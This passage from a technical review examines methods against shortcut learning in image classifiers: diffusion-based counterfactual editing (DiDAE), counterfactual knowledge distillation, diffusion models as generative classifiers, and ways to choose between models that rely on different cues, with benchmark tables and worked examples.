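$$u = h_\theta^{-1}(x,\mathrm{pa}), \qquad \tilde x = h_\theta(u,\widetilde{\mathrm{pa}}).$$

Here $h_\theta$ is DDIM sampling and $h_\theta^{-1}$ its inversion. With a perfect denoiser and unchanged attributes, the two cancel and return the original image.

Rasal and colleagues call this spatial abduction. Its weakness is that the denoiser keeps revising $u$, so nothing holds the person's identity fixed during generation. Semantic abduction adds a vector $z$ from a separate encoder and supplies it at every step, in inversion as well as generation:

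$$u = h_\theta^{-1}(x,(z,\mathrm{pa})), \qquad \tilde x = h_\theta(u,(z,\widetilde{\mathrm{pa}})).$$

A further variant, dynamic abduction, infers a new $z$ at each step to preserve backgrounds and individual features better.

Preserving more of the original can make the edit less effective. The encoder computes $z$ from the whole image, so $z$ may also contain the attribute the user wants to change. If $z$ indicates a man and the new attributes specify a woman, the denoiser receives conflicting inputs. Rasal and colleagues describe a trade-off between identity preservation and control, and they strengthen the edit with guidance, which amplifies the influence of the attributes. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) keeps the same three steps and changes only the guidance during prediction.

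A causal counterfactual can also change more than one cue by design. If the model includes an effect of age on hair colour, making a person older also turns the hair grey. To test whether age alone acts as a shortcut, the user would have to hold hair colour fixed with a second intervention. The method also requires a causal graph and attribute labels for training the generator, so it suits shortcuts that the developers have already named.

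### DiDAE, step by step

The disentangled diffusion autoencoder (DiDAE) of Bender and Morik uses an existing foundation model as its encoder. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) extended it in October in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, which describes Bender and Morik's January paper as a preliminary version.

A frozen model $\Phi$, such as CLIP, first encodes an image $x$ as a vector $z=\Phi(x)$. Inverting the diffusion decoder then gives the noise code, which represents what $z$ leaves out. Only the decoder needs training, on pairs of images and their vectors.

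The second step is to find a set of directions $v_k$, called a dictionary, so that $z$ is approximately the average vector plus $\sum_k c_k v_k$. If labels for the cues are available, DiDAE collects the centred vectors in a matrix $Z$ and the labels in a matrix $S$, and solves the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

$$\min_{\Omega}\ \lVert Z\Omega - S\rVert_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Omega^\top\Omega = I.$$

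With labels, DiDAE chooses the columns of $\Omega$ to be perpendicular directions whose coefficients match the labels as closely as possible. Without labels, it finds directions using SVD or a sparse autoencoder. The sparse autoencoder can learn more directions than $z$ has dimensions, but it describes each image with only a few of them.

The third step edits one coefficient:

$$z' = z + (c_k' - c_k)\,v_k.$$

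In January, Bender and Morik either reversed the sign of $c_k$ or chose the step that exactly reversed a classifier's score. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, that second edit is

$$z' = z - \frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}\,v_k .$$

The step becomes very long if the direction hardly affects the classifier. For example, if the score is 1 and the direction changes it by 0.1 per unit, the step is 20 units long, and the result may not resemble any real image. The October version instead moves $c_k$ to the largest or smallest value found in the validation images. The classifier, or a linear approximation of it, only determines which of the two to use.

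The fourth step decodes $z'$ from the original noise code. DDIM inversion loses some detail, so most of the October experiments use a different inversion. It makes a separate noisy version $x_t$ of the image for each step and records the extra noise $n_t$ needed to get from one version to the next:

$$n_t = \frac{x_{t-1} - \mu_t(x_t, z)}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the denoiser's prediction for the next version, and $\sigma_t$ is the usual amount of noise at that step. Decoding reuses the recorded $n_t$ with $z'$ in place of $z$. If $z'$ equals $z$, decoding reproduces the original image, apart from rounding errors.

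None of these steps uses gradient descent on individual images. On faces, DiDAE makes about 14 images per second on one GPU, while the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which searches for each edit by gradient descent through a diffusion model, makes about one every 50 seconds.

### Retraining on edited images

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses such edits to correct a classifier. CFKD edits a training image with label $y$ so that the classifier assigns it to another class. A teacher, either a person or a trusted second model, then checks whether the intended cue has changed. If it has not, the classifier changed its prediction for the wrong reason, and CFKD adds the edited image, called a false counterfactual, to the training set with the original label $y$. If the intended cue has changed, the image is a true counterfactual and CFKD discards it. CFKD then fine-tunes the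 classifier on the enlarged set.

The training data doesn't show which cue is intended, so the teacher supplies that information. With DiDAE, the teacher can judge whole directions instead of individual images. For two directions, ten classifiers and 500 images per direction, the teacher makes two decisions instead of 10,000. This works only if each direction has the same meaning in every image.

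### An edit that mixes hair colour and gender

Suppose the task is to recognise blond hair. Most blond people in the training images are women and most dark-haired people are men, and these two groups make up 98% of the images. Let $h=1$ for blond hair and $h=-1$ for dark hair, and let $g=1$ for a woman and $g=-1$ for a man. Suppose also that the encoder places hair colour and gender on perpendicular axes.

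One way to estimate the hair direction is to subtract the average code of dark-haired people from that of blond people. With $\rho=0.96$, the difference is $(2,\,1.92)$, so a step along it changes gender almost as much as hair. SVD gives the diagonal $(1,1)$. Procrustes recovers the two axes exactly in this example, because it matches hair and gender labels jointly and requires perpendicular directions. Under complete correlation, however, swapping the axes would fit the labels equally well, so the direction labeled hair could change gender instead.

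Now take a photograph of a dark-haired man, labelled "not blond", and a linear classifier with the score $ah+bg$, where a positive score means blond. A clean edit of gender gives a dark-haired woman, who keeps the label. Training the classifier to give the same score to both images pushes it towards

$$2b = 0,$$

so that it ignores gender, as intended.

Suppose instead that the edit also lightens the hair from $-1$ to $-0.5$. The teacher still judges the hair to be dark, and the image keeps its label. Equal scores now require

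$$0.5a + 2b = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = -\tfrac{a}{4}.$$

The classifier still uses gender, but in the opposite direction. It labels a woman blond only if $h$ exceeds 0.25, and a man blond if $h$ exceeds $-0.25$. The added image moves the weights in the wrong direction, although the other training images would partly counteract this.

If the edit turns the man into a blond woman, a teacher who inspects the image will discard it, but one who has labelled the whole direction "gender" will add it with the label "not blond". This may explain why, in the October experiments, judging directions instead of images made no difference to the correction on the drawings of squares but cut the improvement on faces by about a third. Bender and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement to directions that are less cleanly separated.

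CFKD's filter can make the problem worse. It keeps an edited image only if the edit changes the classifier's prediction. If the original classifier gives hair and gender equal weight, the clean edit gives a score of exactly zero, while the edit that also lightens the hair gives $0.5a$. The filter would therefore keep the mixed edit more reliably than the clean one. Bender and colleagues observe that single-cue edits to faces change the classifier's prediction only about half the time.

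CFKD also discards some images that could help. Editing only the hair turns the dark-haired man into a blond man, one of the rarest combinations in the training set. Labeled "blond", this image would be direct evidence against the shortcut, but CFKD discards it because it counts as a true counterfactual.

The sparsity scores in the October paper give an idea of how mixed real edits are. A separate model measures how much an edit changes blondness ($\Delta_1$) and maleness ($\Delta_2$), and the score is

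$$\frac{\sqrt2 - \big(|\Delta_1|+|\Delta_2|\big)/\sqrt{\Delta_1^2+\Delta_2^2}}{\sqrt2-1}.$$

The score is 1 if only one property changes and 0 if both change equally. DiDAE averaged 0.61, the score of an edit in which the second property changes 18% as much as the first. A diffusion autoencoder that moves straight across the classifier's boundary averaged 0.21, which corresponds to the second property changing 46% as much. The comparison favours DiDAE somewhat, because the model used to measure the changes was trained on the same hair and gender labels as DiDAE's dictionary.

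### What the corrections achieved

The main experiments use three datasets. In Square, the intended cue is the brightness of the small square and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. In CelebA-Blond, they are hair colour and gender. In Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task, the shortcut is the hospital that supplied the tissue image. The shortcut agrees with the label on 98% of the training images in the first two and on all of them in the third. The test sets contain every combination of class and shortcut equally often. The papers report the Gain, the share of the remaining errors that the correction removes:

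$$\text{Gain} = 100\cdot\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{1-A_{\text{before}}},$$

where $A$ is the average of the accuracies on the four combinations. The table gives the Gain for a ResNet-18 classifier after one round of CFKD with each editing method. Standard deviations across four runs are in brackets, and October figures without one come from a single run.

| Editing method | Square, January | Square, October | CelebA-Blond, January | CelebA-Blond, October | Camelyon17, October |
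|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0.0 | 69.1 (3.5) | 18.3 | 16.0 | −3.9 |
| ACE | 0.0 | 38.8 (38.8) | 19.9 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| FastDiME | 8.8 | 66.3 (7.4) | −5.6 | 13.1 (3.2) | 15.3 (3.1) |
| SCE | 88.8 | 90.6 (1.0) | 23.4 | 23.4 | 22.2 |
| DiDAE with labelled directions (sparse autoencoder on Camelyon17) | 82.6 | 77.0 (2.2) | 20.4 | 35.5 (2.3) | 35.0 (10.0) |

All the competing methods follow the classifier's gradients. The October results differ considerably from those in January. On Square, DiME and FastDiME had seemed almost useless but now come within about ten points of DiDAE. ACE's standard deviation equals its mean, as would happen if two runs failed and two had a Gain near 78. SCE is still ahead of DiDAE on Square.

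On faces, DiDAE moved from slightly behind SCE to clearly ahead. The new inversion probably explains most of this. In a single-run comparison, DiDAE had a Gain of 21.3 with DDIM inversion, close to the January result, and 32.7 with the new inversion. On Square, though, the new inversion lowered the Gain from 88.6 to 79.2. If the face classifier started at the 74.3% that Bender and Morik report, a Gain of 35.5 would bring it to about 83%.

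CFKD did even better when the classifier was a linear layer on the same frozen encoder that DiDAE edits, with a Gain of 84.7 on Square and 70.6 on faces. On these classifiers, Bender and colleagues also tried the simpler method of deleting the shortcut's direction from the encoder's output, which achieved a Gain of only 53.4 and 22.6. They suggest that the encoder represents a property along several directions, so deleting one leaves the others, while editing the image changes all of them together.

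### What DiDAE needs to know

Bender and colleagues say that DiDAE with CFKD needs no group labels, meaning labels for both class and shortcut. This claim conflicts with their setup for faces, where they fit the dictionary to the hair and gender labels of the training images. On Square, SVD used no labels and did nearly as well as Procrustes, but the team had trained the encoder to predict the brightness of the square and of the background.

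The experiments on Camelyon17 used a sparse autoencoder without cue labels, as did those on photographs of crocodiles and lizards, where the surroundings are the shortcut. On the photographs, the Gain was 16.3, compared with 10.7 for the best of four methods that need shortcut labels. But in nearly all the experiments, the teacher was a classifier trained on data without the shortcut, and a developer who had such a classifier could use it directly. The results are more relevant when a person can recognise the intended cue in an edited image, which for tumours would require a pathologist.

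### Searching for an unnamed shortcut

DiDAE can also search a dictionary for directions that affect a given classifier. It first approximates the classifier with a few of the 6,144 directions in a public sparse autoencoder. It then edits images along each of these few directions and counts how often the real classifier's prediction changes. It includes an edit only if encoding the new image confirms that the chosen coefficient changed as intended.

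Bender and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats on images selected so that water jets indicated fireboats. The water-jet direction ranked first, with 92 confirmed changes. Another direction had 309 changes according to the linear approximation, the second most of any direction, but only four were confirmed. It stayed in the ranking, and the team marked both directions as shortcuts.

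On ordinary photographs of freight and passenger cars, the ranking found a direction related to railway tracks. CFKD along this direction raised average accuracy across the four groups from 96.4% to 97.2%. The original classifier had misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars with tracks and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting the freight car alone would raise the average by 0.9 points, so the 0.8-point improvement is no larger than the effect of a single image.

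The edits also changed more than the intended cue. The "tracks" direction produced a view along the rails, often without any car. If CFKD kept such an image, it would be labelled with a vehicle that is no longer there. Bender and colleagues suspect that varied photographs are harder to edit because the decoder has to jump between very different kinds of scene, but they have not tested this.

### Comparing correction methods when data are scarce

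Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared CFKD, using SCE for the edits, with four other ways to correct a trained ResNet-18. Their methods need different information:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each combination of class and shortcut, so it needs both labels for those images.
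- Group DRO gives more weight to the combinations with the highest loss and needs both labels for every training and validation image.
- P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use shortcut labels to find the shortcut's direction inside the network. P-ClArC removes this direction, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it.
- CFKD needs a generative model and a teacher but no shortcut labels. It also takes the most computation.

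Eight of the nine datasets have 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, the shortcut agrees with the label on 98% of images in both classes. In the asymmetric versions, the shortcut appears in half of the images in one class and 2% of those in the other. In the Smiling sets, the shortcut is the opacity of a watermark. The ninth set, Follicles, contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose maturity naturally correlates with their size. The table gives the average accuracy (%) over the four combinations when the other methods receive correct shortcut labels.

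| Training set | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
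| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine cases. Its clearest failure was on the asymmetric Camelyon17 set, where average accuracy did not change and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst combination to 75.6%.

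Some of the differences are too small to interpret. The Follicles test set has about 150 images, and its rarest combination probably has about 12. One more correct answer in that combination would raise the average by about two points, more than the difference between CFKD and DFR.

The set-up also favours CFKD in some respects. Its teacher was a classifier trained on a balanced version of the data, which the other methods did not receive. DFR normally uses held-out images, but here it had to reuse training images, only 32 of them in all sets except Follicles. With two validation images for each rare combination, one changed answer shifts the average accuracy by 12.5 points, so that average was an unreliable way to select the best version of a model. CFKD avoided this problem by measuring how often the teacher agreed with the classifier about the edited images.

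Bender also led the development of CFKD and DiDAE, so the study is not independent of the methods it supports. The DiDAE papers do not provide a separate check on the competitors either. The accuracies of Group DRO and P-ClArC on symmetric Squares, 61.3% and 78.6%, also appear in the January paper, and the Gains in the October paper correspond to the same values, so the three works probably share these results.

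Delzer and Bender also tested what happens when shortcut labels are not given, using Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to group images by the features that most influenced the classifier's decision. SpRAy produced no usable labels for four of the nine sets, including both versions of the hair-colour task. Where it worked, it sometimes needed extensive tuning, which would be difficult for someone who did not already know the shortcut.

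The other four methods cannot be used under complete correlation. DFR and Group DRO need images of every combination, and the ClArC methods need at least one class that contains images both with and without the shortcut. CFKD can still be used if the generator can produce a combination absent from the training data. DiDAE's Gain of 35.0 on Camelyon17 was obtained under complete correlation, but its encoder and decoder had both been pretrained on other tissue images. The result does not show that a diffusion model trained only on completely correlated images could supply the missing combinations.

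## Classifying with a diffusion model

CFKD uses a diffusion model to correct a separate classifier. A developer can also do without the separate classifier and choose the label with the diffusion model itself. A network such as ResNet-18 is a discriminative classifier: it learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given image $x$. A generative classifier learns $p(x\mid y)$, the probability of the image among images of class $y$, and applies Bayes' rule:

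$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\; p(x\mid y)\,p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of images that belong to class $y$. Given a cow on sand, it compares how probable the picture is as a photograph of a cow and as a photograph of a camel. Statisticians have used such classifiers since the 1930s. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that modern generative models make them a remedy for shortcuts.

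### The denoising error as a score

A diffusion model does not output $p(x\mid y)$, but its training loss is closely related to a lower bound on $\log p(x\mid y)$. Li, Pathak and three others built a classifier on this relation in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023). The program adds noise $\epsilon$ to the image, tells the network that the image belongs to class $y$, and measures how well the network predicts the noise:

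$$\log p(x\mid y) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)\rVert^2\big] + C.$$

If the classes are equally common, the class with the lowest average error wins. (The 2025 paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but its text also picks the lowest error.)

A lower bound is a risky substitute for a likelihood because the gap between the two could differ from class to class. *A Score-Based Density Formula, with Applications in Diffusion Generative Models* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why the term $C$ can be omitted: it is the same constant for every image and class. Only the differences between the classes' errors matter. Li and colleagues test every class with the same noises so that random variation in the noise does not favour one class.

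Classifying with a diffusion model takes far more computation than using an ordinary classifier. Li and colleagues use 100 noise samples per class, so a two-class task takes 200 passes through a network with 395 million parameters. A ResNet-50 has 26 million parameters and needs one pass. For a satellite dataset with many classes, they add 400 noise samples for each of the five classes that look best after the first 100, for a total of $100L+2000$ passes for $L$ classes. They call the amount of computation impractically high.

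Most of the faster variants spend less time on unlikely classes. *BiGain* (2026) describes the adaptive version, which drops the classes with the highest error after each round. *BiGain* also compresses the image tokens. *Just Leaf It* (2024) prunes along a hierarchy of classes. Neither kind of pruning helps much when there are only two classes. *Noise Matters* (2025) instead optimises the noise. On ImageNet, with 16 training images per class, this took about 24% of the time needed to average over five random noises, and accuracy was 3.19% higher.

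### Why the model cannot stop at the ground

Once a discriminative classifier has learned the ground, little gradient remains for learning the animal. But a generative model that has learned only the ground still predicts the noise badly wherever the animal is. Li and colleagues conclude that the generative objective forces a model to learn both the shortcut and the intended cue, and that the model should then give more weight to whichever agrees with the label more consistently.

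They checked the first part on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, using language models that predict the text word by word. In the discriminative model, the gradient from comments that fit the shortcut soon vanished, while the gradient from the exceptions started high and then decayed. In the generative model, both gradients stayed at a similar level and even rose slightly.

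This result is weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues note that the gradient of a generative model never vanishes on a single example, because training can always make that example slightly more probable. But the model may learn about fur and shadows from the remaining gradient without learning to connect the animal to the label.

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) had already shown that the label has little effect on such a loss. Knowing which of $C$ classes an image belongs to saves at most $\log_2 C$ bits in describing it. For CIFAR-10 this is 3.3 bits, while a whole image takes roughly 10,000. The paper's flow model, a generative network that computes likelihoods exactly, classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after ordinary likelihood training, but 83.2% with an added classification loss. Newer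 generators have largely overcome the low accuracy, although the imbalance in the loss remains. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) reports accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the level of discriminative models, though worst-case shifts remained a problem.

Another experiment on CivilComments shows that modelling the whole input is not enough to make a classifier robust. Li and colleagues moved the label from the beginning of the text to the end, so that the model learned $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ instead of $p(x\mid y)$. Accuracy on the worst group was 35.4%, about the same as for a model trained only on the labels (35.7%) and far below the 61.4% of the generative classifier. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative or Discriminative?* that a model with the label at the end needs only one pass per text, whereas the generative version needs one per class, but moving the label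 seems to remove the robustness.

### Five benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared diffusion classifiers with ResNets on four image collections, and language models with a text encoder on CivilComments. They trained all classifiers from scratch and chose settings by accuracy on ordinary validation data, without shortcut labels. The table gives per cent accuracy under the shift, with in-distribution accuracy in brackets. Accuracy under the shift means accuracy on a new hospital for Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for the others. For FMoW, a collection of satellite images, the worst group is the region with the lowest accuracy in a later period.

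| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA, hair colour | Camelyon17 | FMoW | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2 (88.8) | 50.5 (92.4) | 78.3 (95.2) | 27.5 (51.1) | 53.3 (90.6) |
| Learning from Failure | 28.9 (86.4) | 34.0 (90.8) | 66.3 (90.5) | 31.0 (49.6) | 49.4 (87.9) |
| Just Train Twice | 32.9 (88.1) | 42.1 (91.9) | 65.8 (88.1) | 31.8 (52.1) | 55.6 (89.2) |
| DFR, classes balanced | 31.6 (90.8) | 68.9 (94.1) | 78.3 (95.2) | 26.1 (39.3) | 58.1 (90.1) |
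| Generative | 79.4 (96.8) | 69.4 (91.2) | 90.8 (98.3) | 35.8 (62.8) | 61.4 (79.8) |

Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice use a first network to find the examples to emphasize when training a second network. Without shortcut labels, DFR could balance only the classes.

The generative classifier had the best accuracy under distribution shift on all five datasets, but its margins varied widely. It led the best alternative by 46.5 points on Waterbirds and 12.5 on Camelyon17, but by only half a point on CelebA, where DFR was almost three points better in-distribution. On CivilComments, it gained 3.3 points on the worst group but lost about ten overall.

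Li and colleagues also plotted accuracy under distribution shift against in-distribution accuracy for many training runs. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers lay on the same trend line as the discriminative ones, but with higher accuracy on both measures. Their large gain on Waterbirds therefore came with better learning of the task in general, and the plot shows no separate evidence that they resisted the shortcut. On CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly Camelyon17, the generative classifiers did better under the shift than discriminative ones with the same in-distribution accuracy, which supports the argument more specifically.

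The evidence was against several other explanations for the generative classifiers' better results. Larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, and the generative text model had fewer parameters than its competitor (42 million against 67 million). Unlike the ResNets, the diffusion models used images compressed by a pretrained encoder. Replacing this encoder with a simple compression fitted to each dataset lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 61.7%, still nearly twice that of any baseline, and raised accuracy on Camelyon17 to 93.8%.

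Independent replications of the shortcut results are hard to find. *Conditional Diffusion Models Are Medical Image Classifiers That Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (Favero et al., 2025) reports that diffusion classifiers are competitive with discriminative ones on chest X-rays and skin lesions, but this performance does not show which cues the models used.

### When the generative classifier loses

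To find out when the approach works, Li and colleagues turned to artificial data with a label $y=\pm1$. The intended cue follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The shortcut equals $yB$ with probability $\rho=0.9$ and $-yB$ otherwise. About a thousand further features are pure noise. The generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a Gaussian to each class with a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and class means $\mu_{\pm1}$, and weights the features by

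$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+1}-\mu_{-1}).$$

Its discriminative competitor is logistic regression.

At $\sigma=0.15$, LDA and logistic regression were about equally accurate in-distribution, but LDA was just as accurate on examples that broke the correlation as on the rest. LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands. At $\sigma=0.6$, LDA did worse than logistic regression both in-distribution and on the examples that broke the correlation.

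The formula for $w$ explains much of this. With unlimited data and $r=2\rho-1$, a typical value of the intended cue adds $2/\sigma^2$ to the LDA score and the shortcut adds $2r/(1-r^2)$. At $\sigma=0.15$ these are 88.9 and 4.4, so the intended cue easily outweighs the shortcut when the two conflict. At $\sigma=0.6$ they are 5.6 and 4.4, and ordinary variation in the intended cue is often enough for the shortcut to outweigh it.

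The result also depends on the size of the noise features. Large ones make it easier for logistic regression to memorise a small training set, which favours LDA. With small noise features, logistic regression did better than LDA both in-distribution and under the shift. With intermediate ones, logistic regression did better in-distribution but LDA did better under the shift, which is the pattern Li and colleagues see in CelebA and CivilComments.

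### Two cues that always agree in training

The artificial data contain 10% exceptions, and Waterbirds and CelebA also have exceptions. As $\rho$ rises, the shortcut becomes more consistent and LDA gives it more weight. At $\rho=0.995$ the shortcut contributes 99.5, more than the intended cue's 88.9. Part of that contribution comes from fitting a bell curve to a feature with only two values. An exact model would give the shortcut $\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, or about 5.3. But at $\rho=1$ both models give it unlimited weight because no exceptions remain.

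Complete correlation is less one-sided if both cues are noisy. Suppose that cue $k$ has mean $y\,m_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$, and that the two cues vary independently within each class. The log-likelihood ratio between the classes is

$$\log\frac{p(x\mid +1)}{p(x\mid -1)} = \frac{2m_1x_1}{s_1^2}+\frac{2m_2x_2}{s_2^2}.$$

Now take an off-diagonal image, with the first cue at its average for class $+1$ and the second at its average for class $-1$. The ratio becomes

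$$2\left(\frac{m_1}{s_1}\right)^2-2\left(\frac{m_2}{s_2}\right)^2 .$$

If $m_1/s_1=2$ and $m_2/s_2=1$, the contributions are 8 and 2. The difference is 6, so the classifier gives the first cue's class a probability of 99.8%.

This classifier uses both cues. It is right on 98.7% of diagonal images, compared with 97.7% for the first cue alone and 84.1% for the second. But it follows the first cue on 91% of off-diagonal images, so if the second cue is the intended one, its accuracy on those images is 9%. A classifier can therefore account for every cue and still almost always follow the wrong one on off-diagonal images, because the ratio $m_k/s_k$ measures how cleanly a cue separates the training classes, not whether the cue will stay valid.

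Logistic regression would learn the same rule from enough data, since $p(y\mid x)$ here depends only on the sum above. The generative classifier can therefore only have an advantage in this example when data is limited. Kasa and colleagues found a similar result for text, where 12-layer generative models did better than a discriminative encoder when there were few training examples.

### How the denoising error weighs the cues

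A diffusion classifier may not even follow the likelihood, because the usual score gives all noise levels equal weight. For a single Gaussian cue and a perfect denoiser with the cosine schedule, the average error in predicting the noise is a constant plus

$$\frac{(x-\mu_y)^2}{2s(1+s)^2},$$

where $\mu_y$ is the cue's mean in class $y$. The exact log-likelihood would require $(x-\mu_y)^2/(2s^2)$. With one cue, the lowest error still identifies the most likely class. With two, the score gives relatively less weight to a cue that varies on a small scale. Let the stronger cue have $m_1=0.1$ and $s_1=0.05$, and the weaker one $m_2=s_2=1$. Their ratios are still 2 and 1, but they now contribute 0.36 and 0.50 to the difference in error, so the weaker cue decides.

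In real images, cues that cover a large area seem to have an advantage. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compares a classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, which matches images to captions and has the same text encoder. In one test, each model had to choose the right caption for a scene with one large object and several smaller ones. When the wrong caption changed the large object, and both captions named that object first, the diffusion classifier was right 95.3% of the time and OpenCLIP 99.7%. When the wrong caption changed a small object, and both captions named the large object last, accuracy fell to 58.5% for the diffusion classifier and 76.8% for OpenCLIP.

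Fathi and colleagues also altered the backgrounds of photographs from 20 ImageNet classes.

| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

They attribute both results to the score, which sums the error over all pixels and so gives large regions more weight than small ones. Area cannot be the whole explanation, because a region cancels out of the comparison if the caption does not affect the prediction there, but their error maps suggest that captions often do. The drop for removed backgrounds is harder to interpret, because an object on an empty background is also unlike most training images, and *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) found that such changes of domain affect diffusion classifiers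 considerably.

These tests do not contradict the results of Li and colleagues, who trained both kinds of classifier on the same biased data, whereas Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge and varied collection of captioned images. But the tests do identify a shortcut that the generative approach can strengthen. In the cow and camel example, the ground usually fills more of the picture than the animal.

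## Choosing the model that uses the intended cue

A developer who has trained one classifier that relies on the animal and another that relies on the ground must choose which to deploy. If the animal and the ground are completely correlated, both classifiers fit the training labels and pass a test on held-out images from the same source. Another developer who wanted to recognise the ground could have collected the same images with the same labels, so identifying the intended cue requires information from outside the dataset.

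### Two intentions, one training set

Exceptions to the correlation do not always show which cue is intended. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with two binary cues that each predict the label imperfectly. The data come from two environments, meaning different sources or conditions, such as two hospitals. In one version, shape is the intended cue and matches the label in 75% of the images in both environments, while colour matches it in 80% of the images in the first and 90% in the second. In the other version, colour is the intended cue and matches the label in 85% of the images in both environments, while shape matches it in 80% in the first and 70% in the second.

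Merging the environments in equal parts gives the two versions the same distribution. Both cues match the label in 63.75% of the images, only shape in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. More images would only make the estimates of these percentages more precise. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any such mixture, another process generates the same data with different intended features.

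They tested the example on coloured handwritten digits. The shortcut matches the label in only 10% of the test images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Uses environment labels | Shape intended | Colour intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Training on the intended cue alone | no | 72.1 | 85.0 |

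IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features on which the same classifier is the best choice in every environment. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) does the same but infers the environments from the behaviour of an ordinarily trained model. A method without environment labels receives statistically the same training set in both columns, so it learns much the same model and has to fail in one of them. A pure shape classifier would score about 75% in the first column and 10% in the second, which is roughly EIIL's pattern, and a pure colour classifier would score about 10% and 85%. EIIL's success on the usual version of this benchmark therefore depends on its built-in assumption that the cue an ordinarily trained model relies on is the wrong one.

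If nobody recorded the environments, Lin and colleagues suggest inferring them from other information that comes with the images, such as the date or place. Their method uses this information to divide the data into groups, searching for the division that makes the relation between the learned features and the label vary most across the groups. It then trains the classifier to avoid features whose relation to the label varies. Dates and places can help only if the shortcut's relation to the label changes with them.

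### Labelling the images that divide the models

DivDis, the method that trains several heads to make independent predictions, obtains the missing information by asking for a few labels. Lee and colleagues call this stage disambiguation. For each unlabelled image $x$ in the disagreement set, the program adds up the distances between the heads' predictions:

$$d(x) = \sum_{i\neq j} \lvert f_i(x) - f_j(x)\rvert .$$

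A person labels the $m$ images with the highest totals, and the developer keeps the head with the highest accuracy on them. If two heads give opposite answers in a two-class task, exactly one of them is right, so one label for a cow on sand is enough to choose between a head that classifies perfectly by animal and one that classifies perfectly by ground.

Real heads rely less strictly on a single cue. Suppose the head that mainly uses the intended cue is right on 75% of the images on which the two disagree. A single label then gives a 75% chance of choosing that head, and 16 labels give a chance of about 98% if the labelled images are representative of the disagreements. They may not be, since the ranking favours images on which both heads are very confident.

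With more than two classes, one label can distinguish between more than two cues. The small blue triangle from the WCST-ML example falls into a different class depending on whether it is classified by scale, shape or colour, so its label would show which of the three cues is intended. The experiments on DSprites use four cues but only three classes, so at least two cues give the same class for every image, and the developer may need a second label.

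Lee and colleagues also describe a simpler strategy of labeling images at random. A team can do this before training, because the choice of images does not depend on the heads. But some of the labeled images will be ones on which the heads agree, and these do not help to choose between the heads.

The right head can also be chosen without new labels by using Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that most influenced a prediction. Lee and colleagues applied it to training images that join a digit to a car or a truck. The two heads made the same prediction, but one responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle. Someone who knew that the vehicle was the intended cue could choose the right head from a single Grad-CAM image. If a dataset already includes object outlines, a program could automatically compare them with the highlighted regions.

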